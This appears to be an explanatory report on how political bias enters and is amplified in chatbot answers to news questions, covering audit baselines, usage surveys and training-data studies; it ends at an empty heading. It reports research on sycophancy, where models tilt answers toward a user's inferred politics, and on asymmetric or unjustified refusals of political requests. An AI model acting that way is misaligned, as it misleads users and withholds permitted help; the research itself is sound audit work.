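# Bias Amplification When Chatbots Supply News and Search Answers: Mechanisms and Audit Methods

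## How chatbots answer questions about news and politics

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude runs on a language model, a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People increasingly ask chatbots the questions they once typed into a search engine, including questions about news and politics, and get a written answer instead of a list of links. Language models pick up leanings from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. A *latent bias* is a systematic lean in a model's outputs that nobody asked for and that shows only across many answers. *Amplification* means that the lean is larger in the output than in a stated baseline, such as the web pages behind the answer, a search engine's results or public opinion. An *audit* is an external test in which the auditor sends chosen questions to the chatbot and scores the answers.

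A chatbot takes many steps to answer a question, and political slant can enter at nearly all of them. A good test case is the question "How have the tariffs affected the country?" from the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). For that study, a Princeton group had 160 American ChatGPT users send political questions from their own accounts just before the November 2026 midterms. The question sounds neutral, but it doesn't specify which tariffs, since when, effects on whom, or compared with what alternative.

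### What the model has learned beforehand

Before anyone types the question, the model has gone through two kinds of training. In *pretraining*, it learns from a very large body of documents to predict the next piece of text. Nobody writes an opinion about tariffs into it, but if the documents held, hypothetically, ten articles on tariffs and shop prices for every one on tariffs and steel jobs, the model would be more likely to continue a text about tariffs with prices than with jobs. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes real training text as heavily skewed toward the Global North. Pretraining produces the *base model*, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the tariff question, it may well produce four more questions, as if writing an exam paper.

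*Preference tuning* trains the chatbot to answer questions. People, or other models in their place, compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. No company can pay people to rate every answer, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher. Raters reward clarity and useful detail, but they may also unintentionally reward the answer that fits their own sense of what matters about tariffs. The reward model cannot separate these two reasons because its training data contain only the ratings.

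### From the question to the answer

In ChatGPT and similar apps, the company places *system instructions* before the user's seven-word question. This standing text, which the user usually can't see, can set the tone or how the model handles contested subjects. *Memory* adds material from the user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT condenses past conversations to shape later answers even when the user never asked it to remember anything, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, and with memory off the model can often still use the user's full name, general location and usage data. A soybean farmer and an importer of car parts could therefore send the same question and get different answers.

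The wording of a question also affects the answer. "How badly have the tariffs hurt the country?" asks for a list of damage, and a chatbot that simply complies will give one. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots on same-day news, tested a sharper version of this problem by altering one fact in each question so that its premise was false. Four leading models had answered 88–96% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly. On the altered questions, the best of the four, Grok 4, was right 70% of the time and the worst, GPT-5, 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but still answered only 55% of the questions correctly. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

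Next, the chatbot either answers from what the model learned in training or uses *retrieval*, which means it searches the web and takes in pages before writing. Kerche and colleagues list the cases that call for retrieval, such as a need for current or precise facts, or a subject more recent than the training data. The tariff question is hard to recognize as one of these cases because it does not look urgent. A model whose training ended before the latest round of tariffs could write a fluent answer about an earlier round, and the reader would have little reason to suspect that it was out of date.

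If the chatbot does search, it first rewrites the question. A model can split one conversational question into several searches. In an invented example, a question about tariffs might become "tariffs consumer prices 2026", "tariff revenue Treasury" and "tariffs manufacturing employment". If the model searched for lost farm exports instead of revenue, the balance of the answer would change before any page had loaded. An auditor who looks only at the finished text and its citations will miss this effect.

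Language models generally don't have their own web index. They often send their searches to a search engine through an *API*, an interface that lets one program query another, and get back a ranked list. That list reflects any bias in the search engine's ranking. Kerche and colleagues cite earlier research showing that search rankings tend to favour large economies and the countries of the Global North. The chatbot may then reorder the list by its own criteria, for instance by moving up domains that its developer trusts. Legal and commercial factors also affect which sources chatbots use. The BBC restricts scraping of its site by AI companies, and in the Stanford HAI audit one chatbot cited the BBC in more than a quarter of its answers while three others almost never did.

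The pages a chatbot retrieves can determine its answer. The same researchers sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% the chatbot had failed to find suitable material, and in another 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same theme with different facts. For example, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, one model answered 10%, a figure from an English-language industry site. The BBC Hindi article on which the question was based gave 7%. When a model had the right page, it almost always answered correctly.

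Unlike those questions, the tariff question has no single right answer, so the model has far more discretion in the last step, synthesis, when it turns the pages into prose. Suppose it has five sound articles, on higher shop prices, higher customs revenue, new factories, lost farm exports and a trade deal. One answer could open with shop prices and leave revenue to half a sentence at the end, while another could open with the revenue and the factories. A fact-checker could find no errors in either. Summarising can also narrow the range of views. Kerche and colleagues cite research in which models reduced the several perspectives in their source documents to one. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that most of the partisan difference it found between answers with and without memory was in emphasis.

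### Why the app and the API differ

Most audits of political content use the developer's API instead of the app. The auditor writes a short program that sends questions to the model and stores the replies, which is cheap and easy to repeat thousands of times. These replies differ somewhat from what a user would get. Through the API, the auditor chooses the instructions that precede the question and whether the model may search, and there is no conversation history unless the auditor supplies one. The app adds the company's own system instructions, search tools and memory. The company can rewrite its system instructions overnight without retraining the model.

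Whether to test a chatbot through its API or through users' accounts depends on what the auditor wants to know. To find out whether a lean comes from training, it makes sense to test the model without the features the app adds, which the API allows. Finding out what voters read in October requires testing through their accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project did this with a browser extension that sent the questions and recorded the replies, but its sample was limited to 160 volunteers in five states.

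### One written answer in place of a list

Search engines also select sources, and their ranking strongly affects where people click. But a results page on tariffs lists headlines with the names of their outlets, so the reader can see that a business paper and a trade union disagree, and can choose which to open. A chatbot both selects the sources and writes the answer. Its citations may be indirect, inconsistent or missing, according to research that Kerche and colleagues review. The same research found that readers understand such condensed text better, which is a real gain for someone who would have given up after two articles on customs duties.

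In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. These are shares of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. That implies that about 44% of chatbot news users (4% out of 9%) say they always or often click through. But these users are an unusually keen group, and people tend to overstate such habits. Those who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source.

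Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw an AI summary at the top of their Google results in March 2025 were less likely to click through to other websites than people who did not. Although the study covered search rather than chatbots, AI summaries take the place of links in much the same way as chatbot answers do.

### How many people get news this way

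The widest survey is the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report (2026), for which YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. It found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called a chatbot their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It also differed widely between countries. Press Gazette highlighted South Korea at 14% and Greece at 12%, and reported no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States.

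In the United States, however, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. The two results can both be right, because the Reuters Institute published its figures in June, before Pew ran its survey, and measured use "in the past week" rather than "at least sometimes". In Pew's survey, 3% said often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never, so the share who get news from chatbots could be reported as 3%, 15% or 35%, depending on which answers are counted. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) had found that 13% said they use chatbots for getting news, a figure that does not specify how often.

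Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend as much on what respondents count as "news" as on the frequency the survey asks about. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway*, by the report's co-author Simon (2026), says that 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, but only 9% use it for news in the six countries with figures since 2024. Someone who asks a chatbot how the tariffs have affected the country may well count that as getting information, or as homework, rather than as news.

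Estimates of chatbot use for elections vary even more, from 8% to 40% of American adults in the range quoted by the Algorithms+Elections Project. The low figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October about using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections. The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. A broad question can easily produce a number that high. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in April, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. That 44% can include people who used a chatbot for any political topic, not just this year's elections, and people who did so only once.

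Other polls fall in between because they measure different things. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, though some may not follow through. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 11% of adults said they get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024, and another 11% said they do so at least once a week. That information could include how to renew a passport. Pew's 8% is a safer starting point for estimating an effect on the midterms, because it counts people who used a chatbot for information about the elections in the weeks before the vote.

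However, it leaves out search engines. AP-NORC also found that 37% of Americans turn first to an internet search when they want to check whether election news is true, while 4% turn first to a chatbot. That search may now open with an AI-written summary. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% come across AI summaries at least sometimes, and that the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Across the nine countries in Simon's survey, 57% had seen or engaged with an AI summary in the past week.

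Not everyone who sees an AI summary reads it. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of American adults read Google's AI Overviews. These figures are not specific to news. The Reuters Institute points out that Google turns AI Overviews off for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. It leaves them on for background questions related to the news, such as the tariff question. Far more people probably come across an AI-written answer to a political question while searching than open a chatbot to get the news.

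## Deciding what counts as bias and what counts as amplification

Suppose an auditor collects a chatbot's answers to political questions and finds that, of the answers with any political lean, 66% lean left. To judge whether this shows bias, the auditor has to name a baseline. In a country where opinion splits evenly, 66% is a marked lean compared with public opinion. But if 80% of the pages the chatbot read before answering leaned left, its answers leaned left less often than its sources did.

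Different baselines can also lead to different conclusions about the same kind of model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with those of 184 members of the Swiss National Council. The models' answers were closest to those of politicians on the left and furthest from those of politicians on the right. The paper then compared nine leading models' votes on 48 real Swiss referendums with the outcomes and the parties' recommendations, and on this measure the models looked centrist. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which suggests caution about change more than a left or right lean.

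Those two tests differ in subject as well as baseline, since a questionnaire asks about principles and a referendum asks about a specific law. The format of a test can matter too. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that tests which force a model to agree or disagree may produce a left lean that the model's ordinary, balanced answers don't have.

### Candidate baselines

*Equal treatment of two sides* is the easiest baseline to apply, because the auditor doesn't have to decide who is right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each covering one topic from opposing political perspectives. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. But somebody still has to choose the two sides and decide where the middle lies. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency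 Training* (2026), a judge model compares each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer, and the midpoint earns the highest reward. If the left-leaning sample were radical and the right-leaning one moderate, that midpoint would lean left.

An auditor can check how far a verdict depends on the definition of neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with an AI-written encyclopedia, using AI models as judges and a definition inspired by Wikipedia's own neutrality rule. Because that definition could have favoured Wikipedia, the researchers removed it and had the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. The direction of the ratings hardly changed, so the wording of the instructions does not explain it, although the judges may well have learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

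*Public opinion* has the advantage that pollsters have already measured it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compared six models with Democratic and Republican respondents on 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. For each question, they calculated how far each model's distribution of answers was from each party's. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all questions, but on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. The choice of questions changed the result by almost 20 points. The auditor must also choose which public to use, since an answer that is centrist in Texas may not be in Denmark. A majority can also be wrong about facts.

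Bias can also be judged by whether users think an answer is slanted. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users overwhelmingly see a left slant in some of the most popular models and that more of them trust answers from a model told to be neutral. Perception matters for trust, but users can't notice when an answer omits a fact they have never heard of.

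*Expert evidence* is the natural baseline for factual questions. It keeps a chatbot from treating a well-supported claim and a baseless one alike. But it can't determine how much inequality is too much, and experts disagree on some factual questions.

*The training text* is the original baseline for amplification. Image-recognition researchers used the term for bias beyond what the training data contained. According to *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), this baseline is appealing because it requires no prior idea of what is fair. But removing all the amplification only brings the bias back down to the level of the training data. Similarly, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) note in *Directional Bias Amplification* that a perfectly accurate model by definition amplifies nothing, however skewed the data are. Outsiders also can't see the training data for most commercial chatbots.

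Even when the data are open, carelessly matching output to training data can show amplification that isn't there. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with its training pictures. At first the model seemed to exaggerate gender imbalances by an average of 12.57 percentage points. However, training captions often specified the person's sex, especially when it was unusual for the job, as in "female mechanic", while the researchers' prompts never did. When they compared the output only with pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, the figure fell to 4.35 points. An audit of news answers could make the same mistake if it compared short replies about tariffs with all the political rants in the training text.

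Using the retrieved sources as the baseline lets an auditor isolate the last step, in which the chatbot turns pages into prose. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar baseline. Four models wrote neutral summaries of centrist reports on 1,018 political events, and the study compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Most summaries were about equally close to both.

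In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models three articles on the same issue, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and checked which outlet's slanted facts reached the answer. Across 1,907 questions, four models reproduced a larger share of the slanted facts from the right than from the centre, but the gaps were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and none was statistically significant. In several newer models, slanted facts from the centre reached the answer most often. Lai and colleagues call this selective amplification, but it is weak evidence of a consistent lean. Because the baseline compares answers only with the articles supplied, a chatbot that faithfully summarises five one-sided pages also gets a perfect score.

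*A conventional search engine* is the right comparison for measuring what changes when people switch from search to chatbots. But search rankings have their own biases. The auditor must also decide how much weight to give the tenth link, since few people scroll that far, and whether to count the AI summary at the top of the page.

Finally, an auditor can compare a chatbot with *its own earlier answers*. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, sampled answers before and after changing a model's system instructions and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance. The method correctly judged whether the instructions had changed in 95–100% of cases. It can reveal that a company has altered its chatbot, but it cannot detect a bias that has stayed the same since the model's release.

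### Amplification as a difference

Amplification is the slant of the output minus the slant of the baseline. In an invented example, 64% of the political training text, 70% of the retrieved sources, 66% of the answers and 50% of the public lean left. The percentages leave out anything neutral.

| Baseline | Baseline leaning left | Answers (66%) minus baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 64% | +2 points | Slight amplification |
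| Retrieved sources | 70% | −4 points | Reduction |
| Public opinion | 50% | +16 points | Strong amplification |

All three verdicts are correct. A critic could report that the chatbot's answers are 16 points to the left of the public, and the company could reply that they are more balanced than its sources. Both are true because the sources are 20 points to the left of the public, and summarising them moves the answers 4 points back. A company that wanted to bring the answers closer to the public would do better to look at its choice of sources than at how the model summarises them.

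The small differences may be noise. If the 66% comes from 400 answers, its margin of error is about 4.6 points either way, even if the baselines are known exactly. The +2 and the −4 are within that margin, but the +16 is not. To get the margin down to 2 points, the auditor would need about 2,150 answers, and more if many of them respond to the same few questions. The auditor must also measure the training documents and the answers on the same scale. If a different classifier labels each set, a slight difference in strictness could produce the whole 2 points.

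A measure of amplification needs to record the direction of the lean as well as its size. Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification as the output's distance from 50% minus the training data's distance from 50%. In the example, that gives 16 − 14 = 2, the same as in the table. But if 60% of the sources leaned left and only 40% of the answers did, both would be 10 points from 50%, and the formula would give zero even though the lean had reversed. Seshadri and colleagues leave such cases out, but they may be the most interesting ones in a political audit. Subtracting the sources' percentage from the answers' percentage keeps these cases, and gives −20 points in this one.

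Leaving out neutral answers can also hide a drop in slant. If half of the left-leaning and half of the right-leaning answers became neutral, readers would see half as many slanted answers, but 66% of those would still lean left. An auditor should therefore also report how many answers lean either way.

### Telling slant from other faults

An answer can be slanted without being wrong, like the two answers about tariffs, or wrong without being slanted. The model that misstated India's share of the world's seafarers made a factual error, but only many errors in the same direction would show a slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of political bias to look for in ChatGPT's answers: dismissing the user's view, escalating it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing political questions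 without good reason. Its test does not cover answers based on web search, so it can't detect a slant in the choice of sources.

Auditors need to count refusals separately. A chatbot might write all 100 essays requested in favour of gun control but only 60 of the 100 requested against it, and refuse the other 40. If the essays are equally good, an auditor who scores only the finished ones will find no slant. Refusing 40 on each side would make the chatbot less useful but not slanted.

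*Omission* is about which facts appear, and *framing* is about how the answer arranges and words them. In the tariff example, leaving out customs revenue is omission, while mentioning it in half a sentence at the end is framing. Not every omission is slanted, since any summary leaves things out. Lai and colleagues split answers based on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles into about 71,400 single facts. About 24,400 of these appeared on one side only, and an automatic classifier labelled just 5,200 of those, roughly a fifth, as likely to sway the reader. The line is blurry, and five people who judged a sample of such facts agreed only moderately.

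The last fault is *sycophancy*, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes as a tendency to align with the user's stated or implied views. A sycophantic chatbot gives left-leaning answers to left-leaning users and right-leaning answers to right-leaning users. Its answers average out to no slant across a balanced set of users, even though each user gets a slanted answer.

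In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time on 500 highly partisan questions. Adding the words "As a conservative Republican" to a question lowered this to 14–43%, while "As a progressive Democrat" raised it only to 85–93%. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already treat an anonymous questioner as a researcher who expects left-leaning answers. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

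That explanation is plausible but not proven, because a model's account of its own behaviour may not match the actual cause. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right. But there were only six models, and models that start further left have more room to move right. Either way, an audit that never varies the questioner can't distinguish a fixed lean from agreement with an imagined user.

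### Three test questions

When a user asks whether human activity is warming the climate, expert evidence is the right baseline. Equal treatment would give half the answer to a position that the evidence does not support, and a baseline of public opinion would give that position space in proportion to how many people hold it. A plain yes is not slanted, even if it pleases one party more than another. The answer could become slanted if the chatbot went on to present a carbon tax as a scientific necessity. Research can estimate how far a tax would cut emissions, but whether the cut is worth the cost depends on values.

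Whether the state should execute murderers is partly an empirical question, and a chatbot should accurately report the evidence on matters such as deterrence and wrongful convictions. But no study can show whether a murderer deserves to die. For that part of the question, equal treatment of both sides is a better baseline than public opinion. If 60% of people supported the death penalty, it would be odd to give their arguments 60% of the words.

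Bias is hardest to judge on a subject where one party makes more false claims than the other. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 100 claims from each of two parties, and 30 of party A's claims and 10 of party B's are false. A chatbot that corrects every false claim treats the parties equally, but it will look biased to anyone who only counts corrections, because it corrects party A three times as often. Now suppose it corrects 27 of A's 30 false claims and 5 of B's 10. Every correction is accurate, yet the chatbot is slanted against A, because it corrects 90% of A's false claims and only 50% of B's. The auditor should also count the true claims that the chatbot wrongly disputes. If fact-checkers supplied the claims, they probably picked doubtful ones, so 30 and 10 may not reflect how often each party is wrong in general.

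### Whether a chatbot can or should be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be fully neutral. They argue that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, that declining to take a side tends to help whichever side is stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance. They still think neutrality is worth pursuing, because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and because it is hard to know which view is best. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree.

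Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. A single answer can refuse, avoid the question, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. A whole system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's views or publish its leanings. The eighth way is to have many chatbots with different leanings. Some of these exclude each other. For example, a chatbot that mirrors its users can't also treat them all alike. Mirroring also comes close to what OpenAI penalises as escalation. An auditor therefore can't check a company's promise of a "neutral" chatbot until the company says which kind of neutrality it means.

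Presenting all reasonable views risks *false balance*, in which a weak position looks as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues found a similar problem when they turned articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions they thought called for a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Readers could easily conclude that basic rights are more contested than they are.

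The case for balance on contested values gets stronger as fewer companies answer more of people's questions. A newspaper can take sides because its readers can buy another one. Fisher and colleagues note that chatbots don't yet offer that kind of choice, since most lean the same way. Kröger and Barkett see even the possibility that a few powerful companies could steer public opinion as a danger to society. In its document on how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks for special care as more of what people know comes to them through AI. It wants Claude to stay accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

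Fisher and colleagues mention two objections, that companies have free-speech rights and that people prefer models that share their views. A third is that chatbots are far from dominant in news, so for now the argument applies more to Google's AI summaries. Separating facts from values, as Anthropic does, answers much of the worry about false balance, but people still dispute who decides that a consensus exists.

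### Truthfulness and political lean

Hagendorff (2025) rejects the search for neutrality in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the benefits of vaccines, and such denial is more common on the far right. A harmless model will avoid discrimination and exclusion, which matters especially to progressives, while developers give no comparable weight to loyalty, authority or sanctity. He therefore sees complaints about left-wing bias as complaints about making AI safe and truthful.

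The argument from honesty covers only factual questions and can't justify a lean on tax rates. The argument from harmlessness explains how a lean could arise, but a conservative could accept it and still object that developers chose the wrong values. A concern for honesty and harm is also compatible with equal treatment. In Anthropic's test of paired requests, four of the six models scored between 94% and 97%, though the test measures how well a model helps each side, not which side it agrees with.

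Hagendorff relies partly on an earlier experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday facts, science questions and similar material, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty, which fits poorly with the idea that training models to be honest always moves them to the left.

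Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause of the lean. They had removed the few political examples from the training data, and differences in wording explained the lean in only one of the four datasets. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, later found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the text used to train Pythia, the family of base models on which Fulay and colleagues built their reward models. The lean may therefore have been there before the truthfulness training. But Pythia was also the only model in the later study whose political positions showed no statistically significant match with its training text, and neither study explains why training on plain facts would bring out a lean.

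Ceron and colleagues use "stance" for a model's consistent support for or opposition to a policy. They avoid "bias" because people often take it to mean something that needs correcting. They want developers to document what the training text contains, but they don't call for equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, since giving every opinion the same chance could extend to defending Nazism. The word "stance" also suits auditors, who can show that a model supports a larger welfare state however the question is phrased without deciding whether it should. To call that stance a bias, an auditor also needs a baseline and a reason why the model should match it.

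## Tracing a lean to the text a model was trained on

To find out whether a model's stances come from its training text, researchers need to see that text, so most of this research uses open models, whose developers release the training documents. Researchers sample the documents, sort them by political lean, check the sorting against human judgement, and compare the documents' stances with the model's. This can show that the text and the model lean the same way. To show that training text can influence a model's stances, researchers must also train a model on different text and check whether its stances change.

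### Sampling and sorting the documents

Ceron and colleagues carried out the first four steps on three open models: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from EleutherAI. They chose models whose training collections are mostly English and don't overlap, so a lean found in all three can't come from a shared dataset.

Classifying all of this text would be too expensive. Dolma 3, the main collection behind OLMo 3, takes up 4 terabytes. The researchers drew random samples, dropped code, mathematics and anything not in English, and kept about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3 and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of five other collections. Two language models then labelled every document left, right or neutral. The neutral label covers both balanced political articles and text unrelated to politics, such as recipes.

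| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
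| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, only 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. The imbalance is largest in the example conversations that developers use to turn a base model into a chatbot, but the ratio of 6.28 is based on just 523 right-leaning documents. Some of the imbalance may also come from answers that decline to stereotype people. Several common topics in that data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respectful", and a classifier could easily label such answers left-leaning.

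The overall ratio hides differences between subjects. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model could therefore learn from mostly left-leaning text on one subject and mostly right-leaning text on another.

### Checking the labels against people

The researchers tested their classifier on 2,923 American news articles labelled by people. It identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often classified the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. It did better on 145 web documents from Dolma, identifying 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Since the classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning text, the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. At the rates from the news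 test, a measured left-to-right ratio of 1.77 would correspond to a real one of 1.77 × 0.75 ÷ 0.59 = 2.25.

False alarms are harder to correct for. The classifier labelled 94% of the Dolma 3 sample neutral, so even a low error rate on neutral documents would produce many false alarms. If it wrongly marked 1 in 50 neutral documents as leaning, these errors would make up about 1.9% of the sample, or nearly a third of the documents it marked as leaning. If it had labelled all of them left, the real left-to-right ratio would be about 0.9 and the leftward imbalance would disappear.

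That extreme is unlikely, because in the news test the classifier wrongly labeled articles "left" about as often as "right". But a test on news articles can't show how often it labels a product review as political, and the set of 145 web documents contained no neutral ones. An auditor could measure this with little effort by having people read 300 random documents that the classifier marked as leaning. If they agreed with 70% of the labels, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way.

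Ceron and colleagues also counted documents by news outlet, which avoids relying on the classifier to tell left from right. In the three collections that record web addresses, 80–86% of the documents they could match to one of 94 large American outlets came from a left-leaning outlet. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) leaned left, so these percentages mostly reflect how many left-leaning outlets were on the list.

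### Comparing the text with the model

A document can lean left without mentioning migration, so the next step is to measure support for individual policies. A third language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, including a larger welfare state, stricter migration rules and more environmental protection. Each policy's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In The Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives 748 ÷ 1,374 = 0.54. For law and order, 1,140 documents were in support and 1,568 were opposed, which gives −0.16.

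Two people labelled 200 documents to check these judgements. They agreed closely on environmental protection, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but only moderately on budget cuts, at 0.48. When people can't agree on whether a text supports a policy, a classifier's score for that policy is also uncertain.

To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, and paired each wording with 12 different instructions. Each model answered every combination 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with everything will also agree with the reversed wording, which pulls its score towards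 zero.

The researchers then correlated the two sets of scores across the eight policies. A correlation of 1 means that a model's support for a policy rises in exact proportion to the support in the text, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with its training text. The OLMo 3 base model already had a correlation of 0.92 with its training text, Dolma 3, before any tuning, so human raters can't have created the match.

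### Limits of the correlation

The 2,160 answers per statement make each model's score precise, but each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per policy. For Falcon 2, the correlation was 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost perfect. For Pythia, the exception mentioned earlier, it was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers, which may explain the weak result.

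The pretraining collections are also too similar for a model's stances to be traced to the one it was trained on. Their policy scores correlate at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, but these figures imply that its stances also correlate with The Pile at roughly 0.84 or more. That is higher than the correlation for Pythia, which was trained on The Pile.

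Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used a different method and had the same problem. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases and searched five training collections for documents about the same disputes. The answers from two versions of an earlier OLMo model correlated with their own training text, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. But six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, and only the two OLMo models were certainly trained on it.

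Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model was closer to its training text than to the public. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a publicly available collection similar to its training text and at 0.48 with the views of Democratic voters. With 32 cases, a gap that small could easily be chance. GPT-4o and the OLMo models matched the training collections significantly more closely than they matched any surveyed group.

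A more basic limit is that a correlation can't show amplification, because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Suppose the text scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three policies and the model scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The correlation is 1, although the model's score is twice the text's on every policy. Subtracting one score from the other wouldn't show amplification either, because the text's score is based on counts of documents and the model's on agreement with statements.

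It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond English. In Xu and colleagues' study, the multilingual model BLOOMZ showed no significant match with the English collections, perhaps because its stances come partly from text in other languages. Ceron and colleagues' classifier used an American definition of left and right, but their 239 statements came from European politics. Because language models did the labelling, any lean they share with the models being tested could make the match look closer than it is.

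Even a perfect correlation between a model's political lean and that of its training text wouldn't prove that the text caused the model's lean, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it would be surprising if the text played no part, since a model has little else to learn political positions from and the match appears before tuning. The correlation also doesn't show how much a given change in the text would change the model.

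### Searching for text of known origin

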